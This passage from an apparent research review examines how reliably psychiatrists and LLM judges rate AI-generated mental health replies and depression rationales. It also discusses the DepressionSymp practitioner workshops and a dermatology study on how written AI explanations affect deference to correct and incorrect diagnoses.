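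Something similar probably lowered the agreement scores in the psychiatrists' study. Most of their average ratings were near 4, and for each type of risk their ratings deviated by only 0.46 to 0.60 points on average. For boundaries, psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, so these ratings barely distinguished one reply from another. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative when some graders consistently score higher than others and the items hardly differ, so this figure doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders.

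Differences in overall strictness explain only part of the disagreement. B and C had similar averages across all factors (3.76 and 3.64) but gave the same score in fewer than a third of their comparisons. C was harsher than B on boundaries and empathy, and more lenient on harm.

### Mistakes and reasonable differences

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help. C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and to be open about the limits of AI. The psychiatrists also pointed out that they had to imagine who would read each reply and could not know what happened next. B added that there is no objective test for a good reply.

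The researchers conclude that the disagreement is principled and doubt that more training would remove it. The interviews support this, but some of the disagreement may have come from the wording of the scales. C gave high marks for boundaries only if a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI. A was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. On the scale, a 4 requires a "clear role statement", and a 2 covers both having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis. A reply that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer fits neither level well. Clearer wording could have brought A and C closer without changing their clinical philosophies.

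The paper also interprets C's high harm scores as a sign that C found the replies more dangerous, in line with C's strictness elsewhere. But a 5 on the printed harm scales means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed those scales, C considered the replies less harmful than the other two did, which weakens the case that C's scores reflect a consistent outlook.

Clinicians can disagree about a rationale because they apply a criterion differently or because one of them has misread the post. In the band player's post, one psychiatrist might accept "most nights" as close enough to "nearly every day" for the sleep symptom, while another might not, though both have read the post correctly. A third who accepts a loss of interest has overlooked "haven't lost interest", a mistake anyone can confirm from the text. An average score doesn't distinguish between these disagreements. Graders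 could help separate them by recording the words and the criterion behind each judgment.

### What this means for studies with one grader

The psychiatrists whose ICC was 0.204 were rating replies that gave advice, and they had no list of nine symptoms to check them against, so the figure doesn't estimate how well psychiatrists would agree on rationales about depression. Agreement might be better on a narrower question, although the three graders of quoted evidence in Bao and colleagues' earlier study reached a kappa of only about 0.29. Experts don't always agree on diagnoses either. Jafari and colleagues cite DSM-5 field trials in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

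A single grader's scores may therefore be too high or too low overall. The most lenient psychiatrist's correctness scores averaged half a point higher than those of the other two. In the audit of ReDSM5 explanations, which used only one psychiatrist, a shift of that size would move the average alignment score from 3.15 to either 2.65, below the middle of the scale, or 3.65, above it.

Comparing scores from the same grader is safer, because a strict grader is strict with both groups. The audit found that explanations of wrongly affirmed symptoms were much worse than explanations of correctly affirmed ones, and this doesn't depend on how strict the psychiatrist was. Similarly, another psychologist labelling ReDSM5 might set a different threshold for a symptom, but would probably not accept one that the writer explicitly denies.

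Criteria that are scored separately may also overlap more than they appear to. The psychiatrists' scores for severity of harm and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901. This adds to the suspicion that polished wording raised the reliability grades in Song and colleagues' study.

### LLM judges against human experts

LLM judges are a cheaper alternative to experts, but they tend to score too generously. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three experts who had psychiatric training. The study used 1,000 counseling conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. The experts and each judge scored the 10,000 replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings from the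 experts together and 70,000 from each judge.

In the table, inflation is a judge's average minus the experts' average. Absolute agreement is the type of ICC used in the example above. Consistency is an ICC that ignores a constant difference between raters, so it would be 1 in both rows of the example. The ranges cover the four judges.

| Attribute | Inflation | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
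|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 |
| Informativeness | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Relevance | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 |
| Safety | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 |
| Empathy | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Helpfulness | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 |
| Understanding | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 |

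The model judges inflated empathy scores the most. In one printed example, about someone with constant negative thoughts, the human score for empathy was 3 for seven of the ten replies, while GPT-4o's score was 5 for nine of the ten. The judges apparently gave more credit for warm wording than the experts did.

Badawi and colleagues suggest that consistency was lowest for safety and relevance because the judges may lack the expertise to assess them. Another, simpler explanation for safety is that the models' scores differed little, which lowers an ICC. The experts' averages for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance.

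The researchers averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before measuring consistency, so a judge with high consistency for guidance and informativeness may rank models well but still be unreliable on single replies. For informativeness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a consistency of 0.92 and almost no inflation, but its mean squared error was 0.83. That error is far too large for averages, so it must come from single replies, where Claude's scores typically differed from the human ones by about 0.9 points. Picking the best of ten rationales for one post, as Song and colleagues did with GPT-4o, depends on scoring individual texts accurately.

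Part of that 0.9 may be variation among the experts. Experts took five to ten minutes to review a conversation, and the reported total of 80 to 170 hours is only enough to review each one once. If each conversation had a single human rater, two experts rating the same conversation might have differed by as much.

None of the seven attributes covers whether a reply contains an invented symptom, so the inflation figures don't apply directly to rationales. But the inflation is still a reason to distrust high scores from LLM judges, such as GPT-4.1's near-perfect ratings for coherence.

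### What practitioners wanted from DepressionSymp

Practitioners would have to use the rationales that graders judge for research. *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026) describes DepressionSymp, which was developed over two rounds of workshops with practitioners. It sorts phrases from a post into categories and lists them in the writer's own words, rather than writing an argument for a label.

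The first version, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, had five categories: symptoms, risk, time, lifestyle and medical conditions. Six accredited practitioners with two to ten years of experience reviewed it in February 2025. Their feedback led to a second version, which had ten categories and used GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. Eight more practitioners reviewed that version in August 2025. In individual 90-minute sessions, each practitioner marked the symptoms in five Reddit posts and then compared their marks with the system's list.

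Practitioners liked being able to scan a list, and one thought it could help colleagues with dyslexia. They thought the lists could help them prepare for a first session, assign clients to suitable therapists and plan treatment. Several said they trusted the lists more because the lists kept the client's words and added no assumptions. In the second round, many estimated that the lists matched their own notes by 80% to 95%.

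The practitioners also objected to parts of the first version. It listed social withdrawal, money problems and major life changes under lifestyle, but they considered these indirect signs of depression. Two wanted suicidal thoughts to appear under symptoms as well as risk. They also disagreed with the researchers' rule for severity, under which five symptoms counted as mild, six or seven as moderate and more than seven as severe. Several practitioners considered suicidal thoughts serious even when there were few other symptoms.

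Risk was still the weakest part of the second version. One practitioner saw a statement under risk that seemed to be about taking medication, not self-harm. The practitioners wanted the system to separate thoughts from plans and immediate intent, past risk from current risk, and danger to the client from danger to others. They also asked for an explanation of every risk flag, with the original sentence beside it. They warned that text leaves out tone and appearance, and that some people joke about terrible experiences.

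These requests improved the system for its users but moved it further from DSM-5. The second version has categories for financial instability, fear of judgment and time-management problems, none of which is a DSM-5 symptom of depression. Sleep, appetite, fatigue and concentration have no category of their own. A therapist preparing for a session may find such a list more helpful than the nine DSM-5 symptoms, but the list would be hard to use to check whether someone meets Criterion A.

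Practitioners in both rounds said that DepressionSymp had found symptoms they had missed, and on reflection they agreed with it. The system may have helped them notice real symptoms, or they may have accepted doubtful ones because it listed them. The workshops can't show which happened, because there was no independent judgment of which symptoms each post contained. Testing whether clinicians are persuaded by an AI's mistakes requires cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

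### Skin lesions with and without explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how different kinds of explanation affect lay people and doctors. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographed skin lesions was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI's answer, which was right for ten and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. One group received only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three also received either a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or a written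 explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. GPT-4V explained an answer that another model had chosen, much as the separate explainers for depression posts do.

The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
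| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. They made people more likely to follow the AI without helping them recognize when it was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same size, the two would cancel out for an AI that was right 61% of the time.

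Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people's preference for following written explanations was clearest for those of *low* quality. The explanations exaggerated ambiguous features to fit the answer more often than they mentioned features that weren't there, which was rare. For example, they described a slightly uneven mole in the terms used for melanoma. A rationale about depression would exaggerate in the same way if it cited a real sentence about bad nights as evidence of psychomotor agitation.

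In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with AI answers that were right about 79% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised the accuracy of their first choice by 25.8 points, and the answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wrong AI answers hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format.

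Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use it to form their opinion. But the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more likely to defer to the AI, which is better evidence that experience helps.

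The order of presentation may matter even for physicians. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians shown written explanations, the share classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. However, physicians were classed as deferential if they missed every image the AI got wrong, even if they hadn't copied its answers. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician working alone would miss both of any two images 78% of the time. The comparison between the two orders is still useful, but the deferential share overstates how many physicians were following the AI.

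One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.494 compared with 0.084 without AI. Explanations can also improve specialists' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answer alone and 82.7% when they also had its explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 did worse.

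### The same experiment with depression posts

These results are evidence about persuasion, and the percentages may not apply to depression. Readers may resist invented evidence better in a post than in a photograph, because anyone can check whether a post contains the words "haven't lost interest", while a lay person can't easily check whether a lesion's border is irregular enough to suggest melanoma. Readers would have more trouble spotting mistakes about the criteria, such as treating constant worry as a symptom of depression.

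No published experiment appears to have given mental health clinicians both right and wrong depression labels for posts, with and without a language model's rationale. In an experiment modeled closely on the skin study, clinicians would judge each post on their own, then see either the label alone or the label with a rationale, and could revise their judgment. Deciding which labels are wrong would be difficult, since psychiatrists may reasonably disagree about a borderline post. The researchers could start with posts where the text makes the correct label clear, because the symptom belongs to someone else, ended years ago or is one the writer denies having.
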